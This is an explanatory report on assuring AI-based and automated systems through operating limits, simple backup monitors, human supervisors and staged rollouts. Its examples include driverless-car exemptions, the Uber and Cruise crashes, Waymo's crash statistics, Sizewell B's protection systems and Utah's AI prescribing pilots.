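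If the Commission refuses authorisation, the provisional approval ends six months later. If it authorises the system, Article 40 obliges it to seek a matching change to the UN rules. ETSC therefore argues that the committee, which meets in private, is in effect deciding what becomes normal across Europe. In Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026), ETSC called on countries to wait for an open debate and for safety evidence from Dutch roads. Waiting would have let other countries learn from the provisional stage while only one took the risk. Each early recognition adds data, but it also exposes more people to that risk before anyone has analysed the Dutch results.

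### Urgent military need

All the vehicle exemptions on these grounds except economic hardship require some finding about safety. The US Department of Defense can waive its review of certain autonomous weapons on the basis of need. Without a waiver, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), requires these weapons to pass a review by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and that tests have shown the system to work as intended in realistic conditions.

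The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but a legal review must still take place. The waiver does not require anyone to show that the weapon is as safe as the one it replaces, or as safe as one that has passed the review. The reasoning is that delay could lead to more deaths than the weapon's faults, for example if troops have no other defence against a new kind of drone. This can be true, and a similar argument is made for putting imperfect driverless cars on the road early. But an urgent need for a weapon is not evidence of how often it will hit the wrong target, and officials who skip the review give up their best chance to find out before soldiers use it.

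| | Nuro, 2020 | Zoox, 2025 | Zoox, 2026 | Tesla, Netherlands | Directive 3000.09 waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Low-emission vehicle | Demonstration | Equivalent overall safety | New technology with equivalent safety | Urgent military need |
| Evidence | Safety not unreasonably lower | Description of vehicles and operation; no equivalence test | Comparison with equipment rules | Tests and statistics on supervised driving | The need itself, plus a legal review |
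| Cap | 2,500 a year | Listed vehicles, 50 at once to begin with | 2,500 a year | None at the provisional stage; the Commission may set one | None |
| Expiry | Two years of production | One year of operation | Two years of production | Six months after a refusal by the Commission | No fixed date |
| Reporting | Operations and crashes | Crashes in one business day, monthly reports | Crashes, monthly reports, software releases | Incidents and regular reports under UN rules | Regular reports to Congress on autonomous weapons, under a separate law |
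| Who can revoke | NHTSA | NHTSA | NHTSA | RDW, or the Commission by refusing | Deputy Secretary of Defense |

### When does an exemption produce evidence?

Operating vehicles under an exemption can settle the safety question left open by the lack of a safety case, but only if enough of them operate for the important failures to appear and someone is required to act on the results. Too few vehicles operated under Nuro's exemption to meet the first condition, and it expired without any progress on the general question of how to judge driving software.

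Zoox's exemption has better prospects. Its conditions require the company to report problems in detail, and NHTSA has said that one purpose is to collect data for a national standard on automated driving. But the standard may not be ready before the exemption expires. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million research partnership to help develop one. If that work takes the full three years, it will end about a year after the exemption does. Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029, also after the exemption expires. If there is no standard when the exemption comes up for renewal in 2028, the decision would rest on the same comparison of equipment as the original grant, unless NHTSA makes more use of the public-interest test.

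The exemption might also become unnecessary before anyone has learned anything from it, because NHTSA is rewriting the equipment standards so that they no longer assume a human driver. NHTSA says individual exemptions may then not be needed. If it finishes the rewrite first, Zoox could build new cars that comply with every standard, without the cap of 2,500 a year or an Operational Authorization. NHTSA would keep its general powers over defects and recalls, but would give up its closest supervision of the driving software before any standard for that software existed. A draft bill in the House of Representatives would have required a safety case for automated commercial vehicles such as lorries, but Baker Donelson reports that efforts in Congress appear to have stalled.

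NHTSA could reduce this risk by tying the end of the exemption to results. It could state in advance what rate of injury crashes over the next 100 million miles would justify a larger fleet and what rate would shrink it. Human drivers average 77 reported injuries over that distance, which is enough cases to reveal a large difference in either direction. European governments could do the same with Tesla by agreeing on the Dutch figures they would need, from ordinary owners and including winter, before recognising the approval. For a weapon fielded under the military waiver, the nearest equivalent would be a deadline for the review that officials skipped, but the directive doesn't set one.

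## How do operating limits make up for missing assurance?

Nobody can show that the delivery robot's neural network will notice people in every situation. The owner can still reduce the risk by running the robot only when the yard is nearly empty, or by adding something else to prevent the accident when the network fails, such as a simple sensor that cuts the motor or an attendant with a stop button. A rough formula shows how these measures work:

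accident rate = rate of dangerous situations × chance that the network fails × chance that the backup then fails too

Suppose somebody steps in front of the robot ten times a day and the network misses one person in 1,000. Without a backup, the robot hits someone about every 100 days. If the owner runs it only at hours when people step in front of it once a day, that becomes every 1,000 days. Adding a sensor that fails to detect one in 100 of the people the network misses makes it every 100,000 days. Safety now depends much less on the network, even though the network hasn't improved. The owner instead needs evidence that the robot stays within its hours and that the sensor works when the network does not. Developers of frontier models use a similar approach when they restrict who may use a model.

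### Slow cars on simple roads

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane while the driver does something else but stays ready to take over. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to United Nations treaty records. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice meant traffic jams on motorways. Because cyclists are excluded, a network that is poor at recognising them can do little harm there.

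China set similar limits on 15 December 2025, when it approved its first two Level 3 cars. These also drive themselves under stated conditions and ask the driver to take over when necessary. Changan's saloon may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in a single lane of congested traffic on named roads in Chongqing (Monika, 2025, *China approves first L3 autonomous passenger cars for limited public deployment*). The other car, BAIC's Arcfox, operates in Beijing. Just Auto's *Changan hails L3 autonomous driving approval in China* gives a limit of 80 km/h for expressways.

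The table shows how much harder the task becomes with speed. It assumes a delay of half a second and braking at 5 m/s².

| Speed limit | Where it applies | Distance needed to stop | Distance covered in ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | Changan, Chongqing | 26 m | 139 m |
| 60 km/h | UN Regulation 157, original version | 36 m | 167 m |
| 80 km/h | Arcfox, Beijing | 60 m | 222 m |
| 130 km/h | UN Regulation 157 since January 2023 | 148 m | 361 m |

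A car travelling at 130 km/h must detect a stationary lorry from four times as far away as one travelling at 60 km/h, and if it fails to, it hits the lorry with almost five times the energy. A faster car also travels further while the driver responds to a request to take over. The UN regulation gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins an emergency stop, and the system has to keep driving safely during that time, possibly in the conditions that caused the request.

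### What moved the limit from 60 to 130?

Germany proposed the higher limit in September 2020, four months before the regulation entered into force, so the proposal cannot have rested on experience with approved cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, which excerpts the UN working party's session reports, records that experts from ten countries and the European Commission were "rather supportive". The Swiss expert opposed the speed. The UN forum adopted the change in June 2022, and Driving Vision News reported that the change built on various countries' experience since 2020.

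There was little experience to build on. Honda had leased about a hundred cars with a comparable system in Japan, and Mercedes-Benz had begun selling the first system approved under the regulation only in May 2022, in Germany. Both systems worked only in slow traffic. Even millions of kilometres in traffic jams would have provided little evidence of how a system travelling at 130 km/h responds to a stationary lorry.

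The forum added new requirements when it raised the limit. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists provisions on changing lanes, bringing the car to a safe stop, responding to emergency vehicles and collecting data. The 130 km/h limit is a maximum, and each manufacturer still needs approval for its own system at the speed it wants. In December 2024, the German authority approved Mercedes-Benz's system for 95 km/h. The increase therefore seems to have rested on the extra requirements and on tests of each system, with almost no accident record to support it.

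According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), a later amendment tightened the conditions for regular lane changes, limiting them to roads where the speed of an approaching vehicle can be assessed and handled. On a German motorway without a speed limit, a car doing 200 km/h gains 28 metres a second on one doing 100, so the faster car may still be beyond the range of the slower car's rear sensors when the slower car starts to change lanes.

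The Chinese permits are based on tests. *China approves first Level 3 vehicles* (Li, 2025) reports that the ministry responsible organised expert teams to test the two models. Changan told Just Auto that its own tests covered 185 categories of driving scenario, 49 per cent more than the rules required, and that extreme conditions made up 36 per cent of the testing. These figures suggest that the tests were broad, but they don't show how often the system failed them.

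Road experience will accumulate slowly at first. Beijing issued its first three dedicated L3 license plates on 23 December 2025 (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates*, 2025). If three cars each drive themselves for 100 km a day, together they cover about 110,000 km in a year. By the rule of three, a year without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about one per 37,000 km.

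### Leaving the limits unnoticed

An operational design domain (ODD) protects people only if the system, or somebody supervising it, detects when conditions fall outside the ODD. Speed and location are easy to check with a speedometer, a satellite receiver and a map, none of which needs a neural network. Fog is harder to check because a car may have to detect it with the same cameras that the fog impairs.

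When this assumption fails, the system keeps operating without a warning. NHTSA is investigating crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance system did not alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. The investigation has reached a stage that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). Similarly, Zoox's robotaxis might not have detected smoke.

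Conventional software can also fail outside the conditions it was designed for. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, was exposed to higher accelerations than before. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a study for the British nuclear safety authorities, mentions reports that tests under Ariane 5 conditions were vetoed because of their cost. It adds that many so-called software failures arise only when the software enters a state its designers never meant it to handle. Developers who rely on an operational design domain (ODD) should therefore test the system just outside it as well as inside it.

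### A simpler system standing by

In run-time assurance, engineers let a learned component control a machine but add simpler parts that they can verify. A monitor uses a few measurements to check whether the machine is inside a safe envelope, the set of states from which a simple backup controller can still prevent an accident. If the machine is about to leave the envelope, the monitor switches control to the backup.

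For the delivery robot, the monitor could use a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object ahead. The robot needs 2.7 metres and 1.4 seconds to stop from full speed. Somebody walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second covers another 2.1 metres in that time, so the monitor must apply the brakes when anything comes within 4.8 metres. The monitor need not distinguish a person from a pallet, so it needs no neural network. However, the robot will also stop for pallets, and perhaps for steam or heavy rain. If this happens too often, the owner may be tempted to lower the 4.8-metre braking threshold.

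Engineers can also use a mathematical proof to set the limit that a monitor enforces. The collision-warning network with two neurons provably gives the right warnings at closing speeds of up to 15 km a minute, but misses some at higher speeds. A monitor could send every faster case to a conventional rule that warns the crew if the aircraft would meet within a minute. The crew would then get a warning in the near-collision that the network missed.

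Here the rule could replace the network altogether. Run-time assurance is more useful when the backup is safe but much worse at the task. The robot's brakes are one such backup, since a robot that always brakes won't hit anyone but can't deliver parcels.

In the mid-2000s, NASA flew a neural network with protections like these on its NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter. The network was meant to help pilots control a damaged aircraft by adjusting the flight controls, and it kept learning in the air. Nobody could check in advance everything it might learn, so engineers limited how far and how fast it could change the commands to the control surfaces. If the network went beyond those limits, the aircraft returned to its conventional control software. The pilot could also switch the network off.

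In one series of flights, NASA simulated a stuck tail surface while pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without the network. The network generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, but in roll the pilots tended to set off oscillations that their own corrections kept going. NASA could discover this in flight because it did not have to rely on the network.

The backup faced easier conditions than it would in real use, though. Because the damage was simulated, switching back to the conventional software also restored a working tail. After real damage, that software would have to control an aircraft its engineers had not designed it for, and this is when the pilot would want the network.

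Engineers can do much of the checking for collision avoidance before take-off. ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft, looks up its advice in tables calculated in advance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* explains that these tables are hard to fit into the memory of certified aircraft computers. Neural networks can reproduce the tables in less space, but with some errors. To keep the advice correct, researchers have proposed a hybrid called a Safety Net, which combines a neural network with a conventional store of data.

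Suppose a table has ten million entries and the network gives the wrong advice for 100,000 of them. Engineers can find the errors by running the network on every entry. The aircraft then stores the correct advice for those 100,000 entries and checks it before using the network, which reproduces the whole table while storing only 1 per cent of it, plus the network. Real encounters also fall between the entries, so engineers need a proof that the network gives acceptable advice throughout each gap, and must keep the original data wherever the proof fails.

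The hybrid design works because the table already contains an answer for every entry. If the table's advice for some encounter is poor, the design will repeat it. A network that detects gliders in camera images has no such table, so a monitor would have to catch its mistakes during the flight. The monitor would also need information from a source other than that camera, because a dirty lens could otherwise make both the network and the monitor fail.

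### How Sizewell B relied less on its software

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, which started up in 1995, used conventional protection software, but engineers still could not prove that it was extremely reliable. They therefore gave the reactor a separate backup protection system. A minister told Parliament that the computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and that the secondary system, which had no computers, would protect against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989).

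According to Littlewood and colleagues, the station needed the computer system to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down), and the hard-wired secondary system no more than once in 10,000. The computer system's target was ten times less strict than the one in 10,000 that British nuclear guidance treated as the limit for software.

Using two systems at Sizewell B made it feasible to test the software. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure. At about five minutes each, that is 16 days of continuous testing. If the two systems fail independently, both fail together only once in ten million demands. Demonstrating that rate for the software alone would take about 440 years of the same testing.

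The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the two systems fail independently. Suppose that 1 per cent of the computer system's failures have a cause that also disables the secondary system. Both then fail about once in 100,000 demands, a hundred times the rate given by multiplication. The computer system had four parallel channels, but they ran identical copies of the software, so one programming error could affect all four. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, found that the assumed rate of such common-mode failures, not the rate of random breakdowns, limited the reliability they could claim.

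Littlewood and colleagues are especially sceptical about backing up one software system with another. As a rule of thumb, they credit a second, different program with little more than a tenfold improvement. They trust a very simple backup more, because engineers may be able to show that it is free of some kinds of design fault.

The computer system had no such backup for the rarest faults, but a weaker claim can be enough for those. For example, a fault might occur every ten years and cause an accident only if both systems fail. At the ideal figures, it would lead to an accident once in 100 million years. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 years would lead to accidents at the same rate with only the computer to stop it.

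Britain still limits the reliability that operators may claim for software. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), allows a claim of no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for any single computer-based safety system. Without a robust justification, an operator may claim no better than about three failures in ten demands. If a function in the highest safety category needs several different systems and one of them uses a computer, at least one other should not. Rolls-Royce's design for a small reactor again includes a hard-wired protection system, and ONR considers hard-wiring a promising way to keep that system independent of the main one.

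The same division of work could support a learned component if a simple system can provide most of the reliability. Reactors are well suited to this because engineers can detect trouble from temperatures and pressures, and shutting the reactor down puts it in a safe state. But a car in fast traffic has no manoeuvre that is always safe, and nobody has a hard-wired circuit that recognises pedestrians.

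### When the backup is a person

When no simple backup can do a job, developers often give it to a person. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

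| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Approaches at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Registers an imminent collision but holds back braking | Still looking down |
| About 1 second | Still holds back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
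| 0.02 seconds | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It repeatedly reclassified the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle or other, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It then held back braking for a second to allow time for a false alarm to clear or the operator to take over. A second of braking at the system's limit would have slowed the car by about 16 mph. After that second, the car still did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to do so only if that could prevent a crash, not just make one less severe.

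The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road earlier in the trip. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The car had an independent backup, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the car drove itself. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the results may be too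 favourable, but in track tests by a British research centre the car also stopped in time or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run, and brought back the second operator it had earlier removed from the cars.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the videos. The NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a machine that usually works. Studies in several fields have found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself.

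Better software can make the combination of software and supervisor less safe if the supervisor becomes less attentive. Suppose a car needs rescuing every 1,000 miles and its supervisor succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The supervisor then misses one failure every 100,000 miles. If improved software needs rescuing only every 10,000 miles, but the supervisor's success rate falls to 85 per cent, the supervisor misses one failure about every 67,000 miles. The combination is safer than before only if the supervisor still succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time.

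Private drivers usually have less training than Uber's operator, who had completed a three-week course. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in which Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speeds. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. In San Antonio, the navigation system had probably distracted the driver. In Philadelphia, the driver had drunk alcohol, was probably using a phone and was driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. A sensible operating limit existed in that case, but the software did not enforce it, and the NTSB criticised Ford for letting the system work at that speed.

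The NTSB linked the distraction in both crashes to overreliance on the system. Ford's driver monitoring "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement", according to findings quoted by Collision Repair Mag. The Dutch approval of Tesla's system also depends on driver attention. Investigations of fatal crashes cannot show how often attentive drivers prevent one, so they do not measure the overall risk of these systems. But both paid test operators and private drivers have now failed to pay attention, in cars from several companies, which makes the problem hard to dismiss as individual carelessness.

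People can also interfere with a system that might have worked. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police the self-driving software was on, but Condon reports the NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

The designers of Sizewell B gave people a more suitable role. The automatic systems have the main responsibility for the first 30 minutes after signs of trouble. During that time, operators cannot stop them from shutting down the reactor, but they can take steps known to be harmless, such as switching on extra cooling, while they work out what is happening. In the Tempe crash, the operator had 0.2 seconds between the alert and the impact. UN Regulation 157 requires that the driver have at least ten seconds to respond and that the car stop by itself if nobody does.

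## How are staged rollouts run, and what ends them?

In a staged rollout, an authority or the company itself relaxes the operating limits as results come in, so the early stages have to produce the evidence that nobody had at the start.

### Four permissions in California

California has allowed driverless cars onto its roads in stages since 2014. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates ride-hailing companies, decides whether it may carry paying passengers.

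| Stage | Who gives permission | What the company needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Trained test drivers and insurance |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver |
| Deployment, meaning public use | DMV | 50,000 miles of testing without a driver |
| Fares for driverless rides | CPUC | The DMV's deployment permit and a passenger safety plan |

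The mileages come from new DMV rules, which the state approved on 28 April 2026. Heavy lorries, which California previously excluded, need 500,000 miles at each stage. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), manufacturers must also prepare a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations. The announcement does not include a minimum level of safety that the case must demonstrate.

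The mileage alone is weak evidence. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash rules out only crash rates above 6 per 100,000 miles, about 32 times the average for American drivers in 2013. In the first stage, a safety driver is also there to prevent crashes. The mileage requirement will keep out a car that fails every day, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case for rarer failures.

The new rules add supervision after a company receives a permit. Companies must report system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking, collisions and mileage. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, area or speed, or the weather it drives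 in, without suspending the permit.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, received California's first permit for driverless testing in October 2018 and permission to charge for driverless rides in August 2023. By the end of October 2023, its cars had driven 7.1 million miles without a driver across all its cities. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reported a total of 127 million miles through September 2025. By June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million.

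Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The data on its own crashes comes from reports that NHTSA requires, and Waymo counts these crashes regardless of fault. The human crash rates come from police reports and traffic estimates for the same areas, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. The comparison leaves out motorways. About 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, applied much the same method to the first 56.7 million miles.

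| Crashes up to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The crash counts follow from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated as if the human rates were known exactly, which is reasonable because those rates are based on billions of miles of driving.

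These differences are too large to be due to chance, and they don't depend on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result independently. Its researchers judged which reported crashes were serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to report them to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. Austin was the only one of the four cities where Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers, according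 to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The study ended in 2024 and Waymo opened its Austin service to the public only in 2025, so the Austin result probably rests on few miles.

These comparisons all use the average human driver, an easier standard than a competent driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Its totals also combine many versions of the software, and none of the cities compared gets much snow.

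The record is still too short to judge deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare them separately, and it counts them together with serious injuries. Its 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's test, but that figure assumes no deaths. People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, for example in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver ran into several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. With one death the same test requires about 430 million miles, and with two about 580 million. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that Waymo now drives more than four million miles a week. At that rate it could reach either total by the end of 2027, though each further death would increase the miles required.

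Software with a low crash rate can still have a specific fault that is hard to remove. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because they could run into gates, chains and similar barriers. That October, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove round a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The Austin school district reported about twenty similar cases, some after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars over the problem in December, but Austin's schools recorded further violations, and the NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026. The same month, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the car had driven carefully enough near the school.

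The cars that passed school buses in Austin hit no one, so the crash comparison leaves out those incidents. If the DMV or NHTSA watched only injury rates, it would notice this fault only after a car had hit a child. Reports of traffic violations can reveal the fault earlier, which is a good argument for the police notices in California's new rules.

### Three weeks at Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company, went through the same stages. In June 2022 the CPUC let it charge for rides in up to 30 cars, late at night, at no more than 30 mph and not in heavy rain or fog. On 10 August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected because driverless cars kept getting in the way of fire engines. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was heading to an emergency, and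 Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, but hit her too and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers had designed the pull-over manoeuvre as a fallback to get a damaged car out of traffic after a minor collision.

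Cruise met the regulators the next day. The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned what happened afterwards. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had intended to show the whole video, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing all of it. But the staff had chosen not to describe the dragging aloud, although many people at the company knew about it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA.

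Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers for three weeks after the crash. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It found the cars unsafe for public operation and said Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise then stopped its driverless service in every city and recalled 950 cars.

In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A company driving 50,000 test miles would have at most a one in 200 chance of seeing one. Once such a crash had happened, regulators did not need a crash rate to recognise the fault, because anyone who watched the full video could see that the car might move off with a person underneath.

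General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the suspension may not have been the only cause. But Cruise never resumed driverless rides for the public.

### Utah reduces the checking

In two prescribing pilots in Utah, the stages differ in how closely a physician checks the AI's decisions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax licensing rules for a company for a limited time. One company it has approved is Nolla Health, whose AI issues first prescriptions for acne after examining photographs of the face and answers to set questions. According to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after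 they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes the second stage as covering 500 patients, so weekly sampling would begin after 600.

The table gives the chance that an error turns up at least once, if a physician reviews every case and always recognises the error.

| How often the error occurs | Chance of seeing it in 100 patients | In 500 patients | In 1,250 patients |
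|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 12% |

The first stage's hundred patients are enough to show whether the AI is bad at ordinary cases. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations, so this stage should produce about four disagreements or fewer, and many more would cast doubt on that figure. But if the AI mistakes a skin cancer for acne in one patient in 1,000, the physicians will probably finish both stages of full review without seeing it happen. They also work from the photographs and answers the AI collected, and may not hear about a bad reaction that begins weeks later.

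The pilot's limits make it easier to defend. It accepts only adults, excludes severe acne, and offers only creams and other treatments for the skin. The AI must also choose from preapproved options. Most rare errors would therefore do limited harm, although a missed cancer is an exception. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

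The risks are greater in an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. These include apixaban, which prevents blood clots, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a physician to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone. Full review therefore covers 1,250 patients, or fewer than seven per drug if they were spread evenly. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

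Sampling greatly slows detection. If the AI handles 2,000 renewals a month and makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000, physicians who check 5 per cent will find one about every ten months, by which time such mistakes will have affected about 20 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes even the middle phase as a 10 per cent sample. If so, physicians would check only about 100 of the 1,000 patients.

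The results from the first five months show why the measure of success matters. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first physician to review these agreed 91 per cent of the time. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, but not those where the first agreed, so the second review could only raise the figure. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. If the state had required 95 per cent agreement, the AI would have failed on the first physician's reviews alone and passed once the second's were counted. The agreement lists how often physicians agree with the AI among its benchmarks, but its review plan sets no pass mark.

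The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had heard of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill, which addresses concerns about the current phase but not the later ones. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that temporary oversight in such pilots can quickly give way to decisions with much less physician involvement. Seven months after the agreement, however, the Utah pilot was still in its first phase.

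The state has also learned of some problems through testing rather than through harm to patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, mentions no serious incidents, but says that outside testers found potential weaknesses by deliberately trying to misuse the system. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, most of which it planned to measure in later phases.

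### Approving updates in advance

In Doctronic's pilot, physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. Using early results this way is sensible, but the review plan does not restart the patient count after an update.

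The FDA has a procedure for changes of this kind, called a predetermined change control plan. Normally, the maker of a medical device needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a plan, the maker describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA authorises the device and the plan together. Congress wrote the procedure into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. According to the guidance, a plan should have three parts:

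1. A description of the changes, for example retraining on more pictures or supporting another model of camera.
2. A protocol for making them, which says what data the maker will use, how it will retrain and test the system, what results a new version has to achieve, and how users will receive it.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of how the changes might affect one another.

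Under the plan, the maker can release a new version without asking again only if it meets the criteria. A change outside the plan may need a new application, and the plan cannot cover a new purpose for the device. For example, a plan could allow a system that detects diabetic eye disease to learn to read pictures from a new camera, but not to start diagnosing glaucoma.

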